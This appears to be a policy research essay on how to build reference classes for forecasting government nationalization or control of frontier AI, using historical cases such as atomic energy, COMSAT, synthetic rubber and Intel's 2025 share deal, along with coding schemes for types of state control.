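The takeover rate is 1/7, or 14%, for whole industries, and 4/7, or 57%, for any company or its property. Some answers are debatable, and the second rate would be 5/7, or 71%, if the General Motors bailout counted as a takeover. Hanna's history is only illustrative, so a fuller search, perhaps starting with shipping in the First World War, might also change some answers from no to yes.

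The list excludes the telephone and radio because the only reason to add them is that Hanna describes their takeovers, and adding cases for that reason will always raise the rate. Here, it would raise the two rates to 3/9 (33%) and 6/9 (67%). The researcher could include them if they also added every similar technology that the government left alone.

These rates cover more than a century, so they don't give the chance of a takeover in the next nine years. Of the four technologies that states took over, three were taken over because of a world war or preparations for one. The fourth is electricity, which didn't begin as a takeover.

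### Control without a takeover

In 1933 the US government created the Tennessee Valley Authority to supply electricity and develop a poor region. The Tennessee Electric Power Company, the largest private power company in the state, sued the new agency and lost. In 1939 the company sold most of its power plants to the agency for about $78 million and left the energy business. The government had therefore started its own project before it took over its private rival's plants.

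For this reason, state-led development still matters to a forecast about AI. How often the government has seized companies is only part of the evidence on whether it will control the most advanced systems, because it could also start a rival project and staff it without buying anyone's shares. One participant in the IAPS workshop suggested that the government could ban private research on AGI and then hire the researchers who had lost their jobs. After the September 11 attacks in 2001, the government replaced private airport security contractors with a federal agency, which took over the work even if the companies survived.

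Existing law may offer another route. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) discusses the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president control the distribution of essential supplies and require companies to accept defense contracts. If the government used it to claim most of the available computing power, private companies might be unable to train frontier models, even though they would still belong to their shareholders. *Soft Nationalization* also expects the government to take control without taking ownership, with total nationalization only as a last resort.

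The workshop participants seem to have agreed that coercion was the less likely route. On average, they gave a 34% chance that a government-led project would build and acquire the AI system in question. The most likely routes were a consortium (14%) and a private contractor (9%), followed by a government laboratory (4%). Nationalization (4%) and legally forcing a company to build the system (3%) together made up about a fifth of the total. The share for takeovers could be a little higher, since a consortium could include a nationalized laboratory.

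But the Manhattan Project is a weak precedent for a government AI project, because it had no private competitor to catch up with. Four participants pointed out that government laboratories are far behind the leading AI companies, especially in talent. A better precedent would be a technology in which private companies were ahead when the government started its project. Anderson-Samways and Delaney don't report how many of the state-led innovations fit that description. A researcher could record who was ahead when each project began, then work out how often governments that started behind caught up.

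## Which technologies count as strategic, and which as dual-use?

Adding the telephone and radio to a list of seven general-purpose technologies raises the US rate of whole-industry takeovers from 14% to 33%, so a researcher should choose the rule for including technologies in advance. Most people would agree that the jet engine is strategic and the toaster isn't, but they would probably disagree about the automobile or penicillin.

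### A theory of strategic assets

Ding and Dafoe (2021), in *The Logic of Strategic Assets*, argue that a good or technology is strategic if it has important rivalrous externalities. An externality is a cost or benefit to someone other than the decision-maker. It is rivalrous if it helps or harms one country relative to its rivals. Companies and individual branches of the armed forces tend to ignore effects on others, so, left to themselves, they may invest less in a technology, or rely more on a foreign supplier, than is good for the country as a whole.

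The theory comes with a formula:

strategic level = importance × externality × rivalry.

Importance means economic or military usefulness. Ding and Dafoe call the last factor "nationalization", by which they mean that the effects fall on one nation more than on its rivals, not that governments take over companies.

Because the formula multiplies the factors, a technology that scores near zero on any one factor scores near zero overall. Infantry platoons need M240 machine guns, but most countries can easily make or buy them, so the guns create no externality that needs a state's attention. A new way of brewing beer might give one company a lasting lead, but beer has little effect on national power. ITER, a fusion experiment run by 35 nations, is important and very hard to copy, but its benefits will spread across countries. Aircraft engines score high on all three factors. The paper has no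 scale or cut-off, so researchers could disagree about borderline cases.

Ding and Dafoe describe three ways in which a strategic externality can arise. In one, the cumulative logic, leaders tend to stay ahead because their experience or size keeps newcomers out. For example, Chinese companies still lagged behind the best makers of aircraft engines despite government help. The logic can fade, as it did for steel, which had become standardized and easy to copy by the 1980s. Supercomputer makers, by contrast, learned from each generation how to build the next, which is partly why the US government protected supercomputers more actively than steel.

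Under the infrastructure logic, a technology is strategic when it benefits so many other activities that its developers can't capture most of the gains. Railroads helped American factories and food wholesalers as well as the railroad companies. The same thing can happen inside a military. Germany had better radar than Britain at first, but the German navy didn't share its work with the air force. When British bombers attacked two days after Britain declared war, German radar detected them, but nobody sent fighters to intercept them.

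The dependency logic applies to essential goods that have few suppliers and few substitutes. Before the First World War, Chile produced almost 80% of the world's nitrates, which Germany needed for explosives, and a British blockade cut off the supply. A company that buys from the cheapest source bears only part of the harm to the country if that source disappears. The supplier can also be domestic. In 1988 the American clothing company Avtex announced that it was closing, and it turned out to be the only producer of a rayon fiber used in missiles and rockets.

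Some assets, such as oil and computer chips, fit all three logics. Ding and Dafoe think that AI does too, but that the infrastructure logic matters most for AI because it could improve many industries.

The theory is about when a country's leaders should pay attention to a technology. The best response might be a subsidy, a stockpile or a common technical standard, so a technology can be strategic even if no government has ever taken it over. A reference class needs this separation between why a case is included and how it turned out.

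The period in which a technology is strategic also matters. The paper gives rough dates for most of its examples, including 1850–1890 for railroads and 1890–1920 for electricity. But the US government took over the railroads in 1917 and bought the Tennessee Electric Power Company's plants in 1939. A researcher who counted only takeovers within the paper's dates would miss both. The dates for railroads probably end too early for this purpose. In 1917 the country needed trains to move troops and supplies, and competing railroads had little reason to coordinate their traffic for the war. This looks very much like an infrastructure externality.

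### Lists, origins and budgets

A researcher could use a government's list instead of this theory. The White House published a list of critical and emerging technologies in 2020 and updated it in 2022 and 2024. The 2024 version has 18 broad areas, according to the American Institute of Physics, and includes AI, biotechnology and advanced gas turbine engines. It omits the automobile and the telephone because it is meant for emerging technologies, and it includes electricity only in the form of clean energy.

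A list that began in 2020 provides little history, but older lists exist. The US Department of Defense published annual plans from 1989 to 1992 that named twenty technologies as critical to American weapons. A researcher could take the 1990 plan and check what had happened to each technology by 1999.

Such lists can be unreliable, though. Ding and Dafoe describe a national panel, established in 1990, that gave no criteria for critical technologies and let 13 people from government and industry choose them. The Department of Commerce counted scales and cash registers as high-tech trade because they were in the same industry category as computers. When analysts counted high-tech products instead of high-tech industries, a trade deficit of $17 billion became a surplus of $3.5 billion. Because the military focused on advanced weapons, nobody monitored the supply of rayon.

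Export-control lists are longer and more specific. Under *Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2021), companies need permission to export anything on a common list. Its categories include computers, lasers, navigation equipment and nuclear materials, according to EUR-Lex's official summary, *Dual-use export controls*. The list would leave out ordinary cars and railways. Most entries on such lists come from decades-old international agreements, as *Revising Export Control Lists* (2018) explains, so they tend to be stable.

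Export controls on newer technologies can be very unstable. The United States first placed the most advanced closed AI models under export control in January 2025, and the next administration withdrew the rule in May (Woodward and Rogoyski 2026, *Sovereign by necessity*). In June 2026 the Department of Commerce told Anthropic that it needed a license before any foreigner could use its Mythos and Fable models. A researcher who relied on export controls would have had to add frontier AI to the reference class, remove it and add it again within a year and a half. These revisions would have reflected changes in American policy more than changes in AI's strategic importance.

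Another test is whether a military paid to develop the technology. The internet and the ENIAC computer would qualify, but the airplane, the telephone and the automobile would not. CIGI's *Canada's High-tech Defence Imperative* points out that satellite communication from low orbit also began in the private sector and only later reached the battlefield in Ukraine. Most of today's leading AI models would fail the test because private companies paid for them, so the test is a poor way to build a reference class for forecasting AI. It also selects technologies that often had no private owner for the state to displace.

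Finally, a researcher could include only very expensive projects. *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* does this for its class of megaprojects, with a minimum of 0.1% of US GDP, or about $30 billion a year now. This threshold includes the Manhattan Project and the Apollo program but excludes the transistor and public-key cryptography, which came from small teams. Whether AI qualifies depends on what counts as one project. Woodward and Rogoyski put American private investment in AI at $285.9 billion in 2025, which is nearly 1% of GDP. A single model might qualify only if its cost includes the data centers the company built to train and run it.

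### How a definition can guarantee a high rate

Some of these tests risk circularity, because they use the state's response to decide which technologies are strategic. The problem can be set out in steps:

1. A researcher includes a technology only if it is strategic.
2. The researcher decides whether it is strategic by looking at what governments did about it, such as funding, restricting or seizing it.
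3. The outcome that the researcher wants to count is one of those actions.
4. Every technology with that outcome therefore enters the class, while many similar technologies without it stay out.
5. The rate in the class is therefore higher than the rate among similar technologies in general.

Suppose there are 40 equally important technologies and the state took over 8 of them, a rate of 20%. If a researcher defines "strategic" as "taken over", the class contains only those 8 and the rate is 100%. If a more careful researcher also includes a quarter of the 32 that the state left alone, the class has 16 technologies and the rate is still 50%.

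In general, let *a* be the chance that the researcher includes a technology that the state took over, and *b* the chance of including one that it left alone. Then

odds of takeover in the class = true odds × *a*/*b*.

In the example, the true odds are 8 to 32, or 1/4, and *a*/*b* is 4, which gives even odds.

One defense of the second step is that officials often know more than historians, so their interest is good evidence that a technology mattered. That may be true, and a researcher can use their interest if it came before the outcome and AI has attracted the same kind of interest. Similarly, an insurer can use speeding tickets to predict which drivers will crash, but it can't define risky drivers as those who crashed and then treat their crash rate as a finding.

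A list from 1990 is therefore acceptable for predicting takeovers after 1990, even if the technologies on it are taken over more often than others. The higher rate would be useful information about technologies that officials consider critical, including AI.

The third step also depends on the outcome being forecast. The US government restricted encryption exports without taking over the companies that sold the software. Every technology in a class drawn from export-control lists would be restricted by definition, but the class could have any takeover rate. Similarly, selecting technologies by military funding guarantees a high rate of state-led development, because funding a project is most of what leading it involves, but it doesn't guarantee a takeover.

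The test can count spending by private companies, or spending from before the government stepped in. Otherwise, a technology might pass only because the government had already decided to pay for it.

Applying Ding and Dafoe's theory after a government has taken over a technology can make the estimated nationalization rate too low. Ding and Dafoe note that nuclear weapons may score low on externalities because states have already taken the wider effects into account. Once a government manages a technology in the national interest, private incentives may no longer diverge from that interest. If so, a researcher who tested the technology after the takeover would leave a nationalized technology out of the reference class.

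The remedy is to apply the test as of a date before the state acted, using only evidence available then. This is hard because researchers today know which technologies became important. Military planners who paid for ARPANET didn't initially expect it to benefit the wider economy, so a test dated to 1969 might exclude it, although almost anyone making a list now would include it.

### Two meanings of dual-use

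Whether a technology is dual-use seems easier to decide before the outcome is known, since it depends on what people can do with the technology. But "dual-use" has two common meanings, which produce different reference classes.

In the narrow sense, a dual-use technology has both civil and military uses. The European Union's regulation defines the term this way, but also covers anything that can help someone make or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. In the broad sense, a dual-use technology has both beneficial and harmful uses. *Governing ‘dual-use’ research in Canada* (Williams-Jones, Olivier and Smith, 2014) uses the broad sense and mentions civilian and military uses as a particular case.

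The dual-use class in the IAPS study comes from their list, so its 57% rate of state-led development applies to technologies with both benefits and harms. Quoting that figure as the rate for technologies with military uses would be a mistake.

Two of the cases that Anderson-Samways and Delaney removed as not purely American show how the definition of dual-use affects which technologies belong in the class. Chlorine qualifies under both definitions, because it disinfects water and armies have used it as a weapon. The Human Genome Project could obviously cause harm, such as discrimination by insurers, but it has no clear military use, so it would not qualify under the narrow definition.

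An experiment with mousepox is harder to classify. Australian scientists who were trying to control mice accidentally made the virus much deadlier. The work had no ordinary military use, so it would no longer count as dual-use if the test were simply "civil and military". It would probably still qualify under the European Union's clause on biological weapons, because the same method might help someone design one. The same is true of research on which animals H5N1 flu can infect.

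The narrow class of dual-use technologies may not fall entirely within the broad one. Penicillin, for example, has civil and military uses, since doctors gave it to both soldiers and civilians, but it is difficult to think of a way to misuse it. It would qualify in the broad sense only if unintended consequences count, since heavy use of antibiotics makes bacteria resistant. The definition that Anderson-Samways and Delaney quote includes harmful "consequences", whereas a 2026 guideline described in the Public Health Agency of Canada's *Risk Management for Dual-Use Potential in Life Science Research* concerns intentional misuse.

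Both definitions are too broad if taken literally. Armies use trucks, boots and wheat, and almost any useful machine can hurt someone. Officials therefore list specific items. Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement (1996), an international agreement on export controls, review their lists with particular attention to technologies "critical for indigenous military capabilities". A researcher needs a similar threshold, such as whether losing the technology would noticeably weaken the armed forces.

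AI fits both definitions of dual-use, but the narrow one is probably better for forecasting nationalization. A government has a reason to own a technology or direct its use if it worries about military power, but it can often deal with other harms by banning the harmful use and leaving the companies alone. This is only a guess about governments' motives. A researcher could check it by recording whether each technology has military uses and whether it has other harmful uses, then comparing the takeover rates.

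### Six hard cases

The table applies four of the tests to technologies that are hard to classify. The years are approximate, and several answers are judgments that other researchers might dispute.

| Technology and year | Rivalrous externality? | Under export controls? | Military origin? | Project above 0.1% of GDP? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity, 1890 | Yes (infrastructure) | No | No | No |
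| Synthetic rubber, 1939 | Yes (dependency) | No | No | Not yet |
| Penicillin, 1941 | Unclear | No | No | No |
| Transistor, 1948 | Probably (infrastructure) | Later | No | No |
| Public-key cryptography, 1976 | Yes, but not from the three logics | Yes | Unclear | No |
| Recombinant DNA, 1980 | Yes (infrastructure) | Later, in part | No | No |

Synthetic rubber shows why the date matters. In 1939 nearly all American rubber came from plantations in Southeast Asia. Tire companies could buy it cheaply, so they had little reason to spend heavily on a substitute in case of war. After Japan captured the plantations in 1942, the US government paid for a large synthetic rubber industry, which private companies operated. A researcher who looked at spending in 1943 might include synthetic rubber because the government was paying for it, but the dependency on those plantations was already visible in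 1939.

Penicillin is a less clear case. Ding and Dafoe treat basic advances in medicine as benefits that spread around the world and so aren't rivalrous. In wartime, however, penicillin gives an army an advantage by helping its wounded soldiers recover, at least until the enemy learns to mass-produce it too. So penicillin was arguably strategic, but only for a few years.

AT&T's Bell Labs invented the transistor. The transistor eventually benefited almost every industry, but this doesn't prove that private companies would have invested too little in it. Ding and Dafoe cite a study that found semiconductor firms capture most of the benefits of their research. If that was true in 1948, AT&T had enough incentive to develop the transistor and the state had less reason to intervene. But AT&T soon licensed the transistor to other companies for modest fees, so it probably gave away most of the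 value.

Recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genes from different organisms, began as published research that scientists in any country could read, so its benefits were hardly rivalrous in 1973. Ding and Dafoe count it as strategic from 1980. By then, companies were forming to exploit it, and a rival country couldn't acquire their staff and experience just by reading published papers.

Public-key cryptography exposes a gap in the theory. It strengthened American commerce, but it also allowed foreign governments to hide their messages from American intelligence. A software company that sold encryption abroad didn't pay for the lost intelligence, so this was an important rivalrous externality. But none of the three logics describes it, since the harm came from rivals obtaining the technology too easily. (Even its origin is disputable. British government mathematicians discovered the method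 in secret a few years before American academics published it.)

Ding and Dafoe accept that there may be other logics. Another could be called leakage, and it would cover technologies that harm a country when its rivals get them. Leakage seems especially relevant to AI. Woodward and Rogoyski cite reports that the June 2026 order to Anthropic followed the discovery of a way around its models' safeguards, which exposed the models' ability to find and exploit software vulnerabilities.

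### A membership rule

A researcher could combine the theory, the extra logic and the requirement for early evidence into the following rule. Start with a list of technologies that someone compiled for another purpose. For a particular country and test year, include a technology if it meets all four conditions:

1. At least one private company in the country was developing or operating the technology.
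2. Two independent sources outside the government expected it to matter to several industries or to the armed forces as a whole.
3. Private companies had too little reason to serve the national interest on their own. This could be because an early lead would be hard to overcome (cumulative), the benefits would spread far beyond the companies (infrastructure), essential supplies were vulnerable (dependency), or rivals could use the technology against the country (leakage).
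4. The effect would change the country's position relative to its rivals, instead of helping or harming all of them about equally.

The first test year is the year a company in the country first sold the technology or demonstrated it in public. The researcher repeats the test every ten years, because a technology can become strategic later or stop being strategic. All the evidence must date from the test year or earlier. Government funding, purchases, restrictions and seizures don't count for or against a technology. The researcher records the sources and the reason for each answer so others can check them.

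The ten-year interval is close to the nine years covered by a forecast from 2027 to 2035. Using the same interval for every technology also stops the researcher from choosing a year just before a famous takeover. The two-source requirement is arbitrary, but without some minimum, almost any technology could make the list on its inventor's word alone.

Under this rule, electricity, synthetic rubber and recombinant DNA should enter the class at some point, and the transistor probably should too. Public-key cryptography enters once companies begin to sell it, because of leakage. The automobile probably enters in the early twentieth century, since cheap road transport helped many other industries and most of that benefit stayed within the country. The toaster never enters, and careful researchers might still disagree about whether penicillin does.

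AI meets the first three conditions fairly easily. The fourth is easier to dispute, because anyone with enough computing power can run the open-weight models that Chinese companies release. If these models were as good as the best American ones, the United States would have little advantage left to protect. In July 2026, British and American government testers compared one of them, Kimi K3, with leading closed models on 41 tasks that involved attacking a web browser's software. Woodward and Rogoyski report that Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of break-in, while the most capable closed models achieved it on about twenty tasks on average. For now, AI seems to belong in the class, but that could change if the gap closes.

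The rule leaves out oil, which is strategic but not a technology, and the textile mills and department stores that the US government seized during the Second World War. It also leaves out harmful technologies that had little effect on national power. It will miss secret projects, which leave no public evidence at the time, and will be late to include technologies whose importance few people foresaw.

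The largest omission is the atomic bomb, which is excluded, like every other technology that had no private developer to displace. A researcher who wants to forecast whether the government will start its own AI project could include these cases by dropping the first condition and using the start of serious research as the test year.

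## Which outcomes should be distinguished, and how is each one recognized?

For each technology on the list, the researcher has to record what the government did with it. In the 2024 count, the atomic bomb and the first synthetic virus both scored 1, although the government kept the bomb to itself and the scientists who made the virus published their method. A more detailed scheme could distinguish four outcomes: state monopoly, chartered corporation, regulated private firm and release. A coder can usually identify the outcome from the text of a law or regulation, and a second coder can check the answer by reading the same text.

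### Four outcomes and their clear cases

In a state monopoly, only the government may own or operate the technology, directly or through contractors. A case qualifies if the law forbids private companies to own the technology or produce it on their own account.

The clearest American case is the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, which made a new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, the "exclusive owner of all facilities for the production of fissionable material", mainly plutonium and enriched uranium. The Commission also owned all such material in the country, including any that private researchers might later make with their own money, though it had to compensate them. Congress revoked patents useful only for producing the material or for atomic weapons, again with compensation. A company could still run a production plant, but the Commission owned it, inspected the work frequently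 and had to approve any subcontractor.

Even this monopoly allowed some private activity. A private laboratory could own production equipment for research if the equipment was too slow to make enough material for a bomb within a reasonable time. The Commission had to supply material for independent research, and it could license industrial uses 90 days after Congress received a report on them. A coder who required the complete absence of private activity would probably never find a state monopoly. It makes more sense to ask whether the state has a monopoly on production at the scale that matters, which in this case was enough material for a bomb.

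A law's exceptions need as much attention as its main rule. The 2010 edition of the U.S. Code still makes the Commission the "exclusive owner" of production facilities, except those it has licensed. Someone who read only the first line would record a monopoly that the law no longer required.

A chartered corporation is a company created by a special law, with a public mandate and some government influence over its board or shares. COMSAT, the Communications Satellite Corporation, is a clear example. AT&T already had its own satellite, Telstar, in orbit when Congress passed the *Communications Satellite Act of 1962*. The act authorized a new company to build and run a commercial satellite system, and specified that the company would operate for profit and not be a government agency.

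The president appointed three of COMSAT's fifteen directors, with the Senate's consent. The communications companies that held shares elected six, and the other shareholders elected six. No communications company could vote for more than three candidates, which kept AT&T from choosing all six industry directors. Together, these companies could own no more than half of the voting shares, and no other shareholder could own more than 10%. According to the Museum of Broadcast Communications' *Communications Satellite Corporation*, AT&T, ITT and Western Union were among the owners of the industry's half. In Public Law 91-3, Congress later revised the rules for electing the board but kept the three presidential appointees.

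The government therefore had a fifth of the board seats without having to own shares. It also had influence through the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which approved the satellite system's technical characteristics and could require COMSAT to expand it. Because COMSAT was both chartered and regulated, a coder should look for a charter before looking for regulation.

In the third outcome, a regulated private firm, private owners keep control under licences or rules specific to the technology. General laws on tax, fraud or competition don't count, because every company would then qualify. American broadcasting fits this definition. Under Title 47 of the U.S. Code (2018), which contains the Communications Act of 1934, licences allow the use of radio channels, "but not the ownership thereof", for limited periods. The FCC assigns each station's frequency, limits its power and hours of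 operation, and may inspect its equipment, but the owners keep the station and its profits. Congress had used almost the same words about channels in the Radio Act of 1927, before the FCC existed.

Broadcasting also shows why a coder has to specify what is being coded. Private companies own the transmitters, but nobody can own a channel. The federal government also runs its own radio stations, which the U.S. Code exempts from the FCC's licensing rules. For a forecast about nationalizing companies, the relevant unit is the broadcaster, which is a regulated private firm.

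Release means that the state gives up exclusive control and lets others build or use the technology. Unlike the other outcomes, release is a change, so recognizing it requires comparing two dates. The government must have reserved the technology for itself, in law or in practice, at the earlier date, and others must be able to build or use it without special permission at the later date.

Encryption, which the government nearly monopolized until the 1970s, had gone through this change by about 2000. According to Vermeer, the National Security Agency warned an engineering society that a symposium on cryptography would break the arms-export rules. Companies could not sell strong encryption abroad unless, for example, their products included a spare key for authorized requests. New laws and free-speech lawsuits then made the rules harder to enforce, and the government dropped most of them.

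GPS, the satellite navigation system, also counts as a release, but the state gave up much less control over it than over encryption. The US military built the satellites and still runs them. The government let civilians use the signals, and in 2000 it stopped deliberately making the civilian signal less accurate. Civilians gained a free service but no say over the satellites, so the state gave up only exclusive use. With encryption, the state kept almost no control, and companies became free to sell products they already owned.

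### Four questions behind the labels

The labels hide such differences because each one combines answers to several questions. A researcher could record the answers separately:

1. Who owns the company, plant or equipment that makes or runs the technology? The answer is the state, private owners, or both (shared).
2. Who decides on its development, meaning what to build next and whether to stop? The answer is again the state, private owners, or both.
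3. Who may produce or operate it? The answer is only the state and its contractors, a company that a special law created, anyone with a permit specific to the technology, or anyone at all.
4. Who may use it? The answer is only the state, anyone with a permit, or anyone at all.

These allow 3 × 3 × 4 × 3 = 108 combinations. Most probably never occur, but four labels are unlikely to be enough for the rest.

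The labels then follow from the answers:

- It is a state monopoly if the state owns the technology and only the state and its contractors may produce it.
- It is a chartered corporation if a company that a special law created produces it, and the state shares in the ownership or the decisions.
- It is a regulated private firm if the owners are private, the state doesn't make the development decisions alone, and producing or using the technology takes a permit or is subject to other rules specific to it.
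- It is a release if production or use used to be for the state only, and anyone may now use the technology without a permit.

If none of these fits, the researcher should leave the label blank. For example, labelling a company that sells an ordinary product under ordinary law a "regulated private firm" would exaggerate the state's role. The third rule also settles cases where two labels overlap. American companies that own nuclear power plants are regulated private firms because they need a licence to build and run a plant, even though being allowed to own one, as they have been since the 1950s, looks like a release.

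The answers to the four questions can support different conclusions about whether a technology was nationalized. Under the 1946 act, the state owned the plants and made the decisions, but hospitals could use radioactive material for treatment. COMSAT had private owners, but they shared the decisions with presidential appointees and regulators. A score of 0 or 1 therefore depends on which question the coder considers first.

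The four questions don't cover secrecy. Under the Atomic Energy Act, a person who revealed restricted data in order to injure the United States could face the death penalty. A government could let a company keep its plant but classify all its research, which would change the company a great deal without necessarily changing any of the four answers. A researcher who thinks secrecy matters for AI could add a fifth question about who may publish.

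### Arrangements that fit none of the labels

The table applies the questions to five arrangements that a coder is likely to meet.

| Arrangement | Owner | Decides on development | May produce | May use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic rubber plants, 1943 | State | State | With a permit | With a permit |
| Aircraft carriers | Private shipyard | State | Anyone, in law | State only |
| Intel after the 2025 share deal | Shared | Private | Anyone | Anyone |
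| U.S. Steel after the 2025 golden share | Private | Shared | Anyone | Anyone |
| A compelled defense order | Private | Shared | Anyone | State first |

Companies ran government-owned plants in the wartime rubber program, as they did under the Atomic Energy Commission's contracts. But Congress banned private ownership of plutonium plants, whereas a few companies owned synthetic rubber plants throughout the war. The rubber program is therefore not a state monopoly, and none of the other labels fits it either. "State-owned plants" would be a reasonable fifth label.

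In single-buyer contracting, a company stays privately owned, but the government controls what it makes. For example, shareholders own the Virginia shipyard that builds the US Navy's aircraft carriers, but the Navy is the only buyer and decides what the yard builds. Without the Navy's orders, the yard would have little work. The Cairo Review predicts that AI companies will move toward something like this, with private ownership, security clearances and government priority in a crisis. A coder who looked only at ownership would miss this change.

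Intel is the opposite case, because the government gained part ownership but little control. In August 2025 it agreed to take 433.3 million shares, or 9.9% of the company, according to Bloomberg's *US Takes Nearly 10% Intel Stake, Clinching Unorthodox Deal* (2025). It paid with $8.9 billion in grants it had already promised Intel but not yet handed over.

Even the size of the stake is open to argument, because it depends on which shares are counted. Intel (2025) reported that the Department of Commerce received about 274.6 million shares when the deal closed on 27 August. Another 158.7 million went into escrow, where a third party holds them until certain conditions are met. Without the escrowed shares, the government had roughly 6% of Intel. The department also received a warrant to buy up to 240.5 million more shares under certain conditions, which would increase its holding by more than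 half.

The shares give the government little power. Under the agreement Intel described in a filing on 22 August, the department must vote for the board's nominees and proposals and against any others, with some exceptions. Intel said the government would not seek a board seat, as The Jerusalem Post reported in *Trump's latest corporate move sees US take 10% equity stake in Intel*. According to TechRepublic's *US Government Secures 10% Stake in Intel in an Unprecedented Deal*, Intel warned investors that the stake reduces the voting and governance rights of its other shareholders. The deal may therefore have strengthened Intel's managers more than the government, since the managers can usually count on the department's large block of votes.

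The government had 20% of the board seats at COMSAT without needing any shares, while at Intel it has 9.9% of the shares and no seats. A 10% ownership threshold would exclude both companies. Counting any stake at all would include Intel but still exclude COMSAT, where officials had much more say.

The formal terms may understate the government's control. Intel depends on the government for subsidies and export licences, and the government is also a large shareholder, so Intel's managers might follow its wishes whatever the voting agreement requires. A coder can't see that influence in a filing. It is probably best to code the formal terms and change the answer if there is evidence that officials forced a decision.

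The same issue could soon arise with AI companies. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, mentions reports that OpenAI has discussed giving the government a 5% stake. He recommends that governments hold such shares through a separate public fund with limited or no voting rights, so that citizens benefit financially but officials get no special power over the models. Governments that follow this advice would deliberately own part of a company while having little or no say in its decisions.

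A golden share gives its holder a veto over certain decisions, however little of the company it represents. The US government received one in U.S. Steel in 2025, when Japan's Nippon Steel bought the company. The government can block some decisions, such as moving the headquarters out of Pittsburgh, but it can't tell the company what to do. It therefore shares in decision-making while owning essentially none of the company. How much control a golden share gives depends on which decisions it covers. For an AI company, a veto over model releases would matter far more than a veto over the location of its headquarters.

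Compelled production is harder to code because the same law can support very different actions. Under the Defense Production Act, the president can require a company to put a defense order ahead of its other customers. The company keeps its owners and then returns to its other customers. In 2023 the government used the same act to make AI developers report safety-test results and large computing clusters, as The Cairo Review notes. A reporting rule changes none of the four answers, but an order that took most of a company's computing power for several years would change at least two. A coder should therefore record each order and ignore what the law might have allowed.

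### Twelve technologies as a demonstration

The next table codes twelve American technologies. It is an illustration, not a proper reference class, because the twelve weren't drawn from an independent list. Each technology is coded for a year when its arrangement had more or less settled, and a different year would sometimes give a different code. The table omits temporary seizures, such as the Navy's control of radio in the First World War. "Permit" means that others must get permission or follow rules specific to the technology.

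| Technology and year | Owner | Decides | May produce | May use | Code | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radio, 1934 | Private | Private | Permit | Permit | Regulated private firm | Stations need a licence for a channel that they can't own |
| Telephone, 1934 | Private | Private | Permit | Anyone | Regulated private firm | AT&T kept its network under federal rules for carriers |
| Aircraft manufacture, 1950 | Private | Shared | Permit | Permit | Regulated private firm | Companies needed safety certificates, and the military chose what it ordered |
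| Synthetic rubber, 1943 | State | State | Permit | Permit | None (state-owned plants) | Companies ran plants that the government had paid for and owned |
| Nuclear fission, 1946 | State | State | State only | Permit | State monopoly | Congress banned private ownership of production plants |
| Electronic computer, 1951 | Private | Private | Anyone | Anyone | None | The Army paid for ENIAC, but companies soon sold computers freely |
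| Integrated circuit, 1965 | Private | Private | Anyone | Anyone | None | The government was a large early customer and little more |
| Communications satellites, 1962 | Private | Shared | Chartered company | Permit | Chartered corporation | Congress created COMSAT, and the president named three directors |
| Space launch, 1962 | State | State | State only | Permit | State monopoly | Satellite owners had to buy launches from the government |
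| GPS, 2000 | State | State | Anyone | Anyone | Release | Civilians may use a system that the military still runs |
| Public-key cryptography, 2000 | Private | Private | Anyone | Anyone | Release | The government dropped most export restrictions |
| Recombinant DNA, 1980 | Private | Private | Permit | Permit | Regulated private firm | Federal safety rules covered publicly funded work |

Many of these codes are open to dispute. Space launch, for example, was a government monopoly in practice, but a coder who required a legal ban would not label it one, because no law reserved rockets for the government as the Atomic Energy Act reserved plutonium. The Communications Satellite Act offers indirect evidence of the monopoly. In it, Congress authorized COMSAT to buy launches from the US government and told NASA to provide them at COMSAT's expense.

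The telephone could be coded "shared" under decisions, because the FCC's *Communications Act of 1934, as Amended* covers communication by wire as well as by radio, and telephone companies needed the agency's approval for new interstate lines. "Regulated" may be too strong for recombinant DNA, because the rules bound researchers who took federal money, while companies mostly followed them by choice. Computers and integrated circuits would count as regulated if export controls were treated as technology-specific permits. GPS is coded "anyone" under production because no law stops a company from building a rival navigation system, but a coder could answer "state only" because only the state can run GPS itself.

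If only a state monopoly counts as state control, 2 of the 12 technologies qualify, nuclear fission and space launch, for a base rate of 17%. If a chartered corporation and state-owned plants also count, communications satellites and synthetic rubber qualify too, and the base rate rises to 4 of 12, or 33%.

The disputed codes widen the range. If space launch doesn't count because there was no legal ban, the narrow rate falls to 1/12, or 8%. If aircraft manufacture is coded as of 1943, when the government owned many of the newest factories, the broad rate rises to 5/12, or 42%. People who agree on every historical fact could therefore report that the state took control in 8% of cases or in 42%, and a forecaster might well expect very different things for OpenAI depending on which figure they read.

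Each of the four questions also has its own rate. The state owned 4 of the 12 technologies (33%). It made the development decisions alone for the same 4 and shared them for 2 more, so the rate for decisions rises to 50% if shared decisions count. It reserved production for itself and its contractors in 2 cases (17%), and reserved use for itself in none. These rates are easier to interpret than a single rate for "control", because a forecaster can choose the one that matches their question. Someone who worries that the public will lose access to AI needs the rate for use, while an investor in Anthropic would care more about ownership.

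These figures describe state control in general, including projects the government started itself. Nuclear fission, space launch and GPS had no private owner to displace, so they aren't cases at risk of a takeover. Of the nine remaining technologies, none became a state monopoly and two (22%) meet the broad definition. Even those two are doubtful as takeovers, because the government built new rubber plants instead of seizing old ones, and AT&T kept its property when COMSAT got the satellite business.

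### Does soft nationalization count?

The cut-off could be lower still. Convergence Analysis's essay *Soft Nationalization* distinguishes total nationalization, in which a government takes full ownership and control of an industry, from "soft nationalization", a wide range of policies that increase a government's control over what private companies do, usually without full ownership.

The essay sorts the policies into thirteen groups. The mildest include reporting requirements, government contracts and officials stationed inside AI companies. Stronger ones include government seats on the board, official approval before a large training run, and limits on computing power. The strongest include government ownership of a majority of the shares and a complete buyout, so they overlap with total nationalization.

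The main reason to count soft nationalization is that governments may be able to get what they want without ownership. If officials could stop any of a company's training runs, choose its customers and read its research, it would be strange to record the company as "not nationalized" just because the government owned none of its shares. Kalash goes further and argues that nationalization begins with things like equity stakes, subsidies, export controls and dependence on government purchases, and that by this definition the nationalization of AI has already begun.

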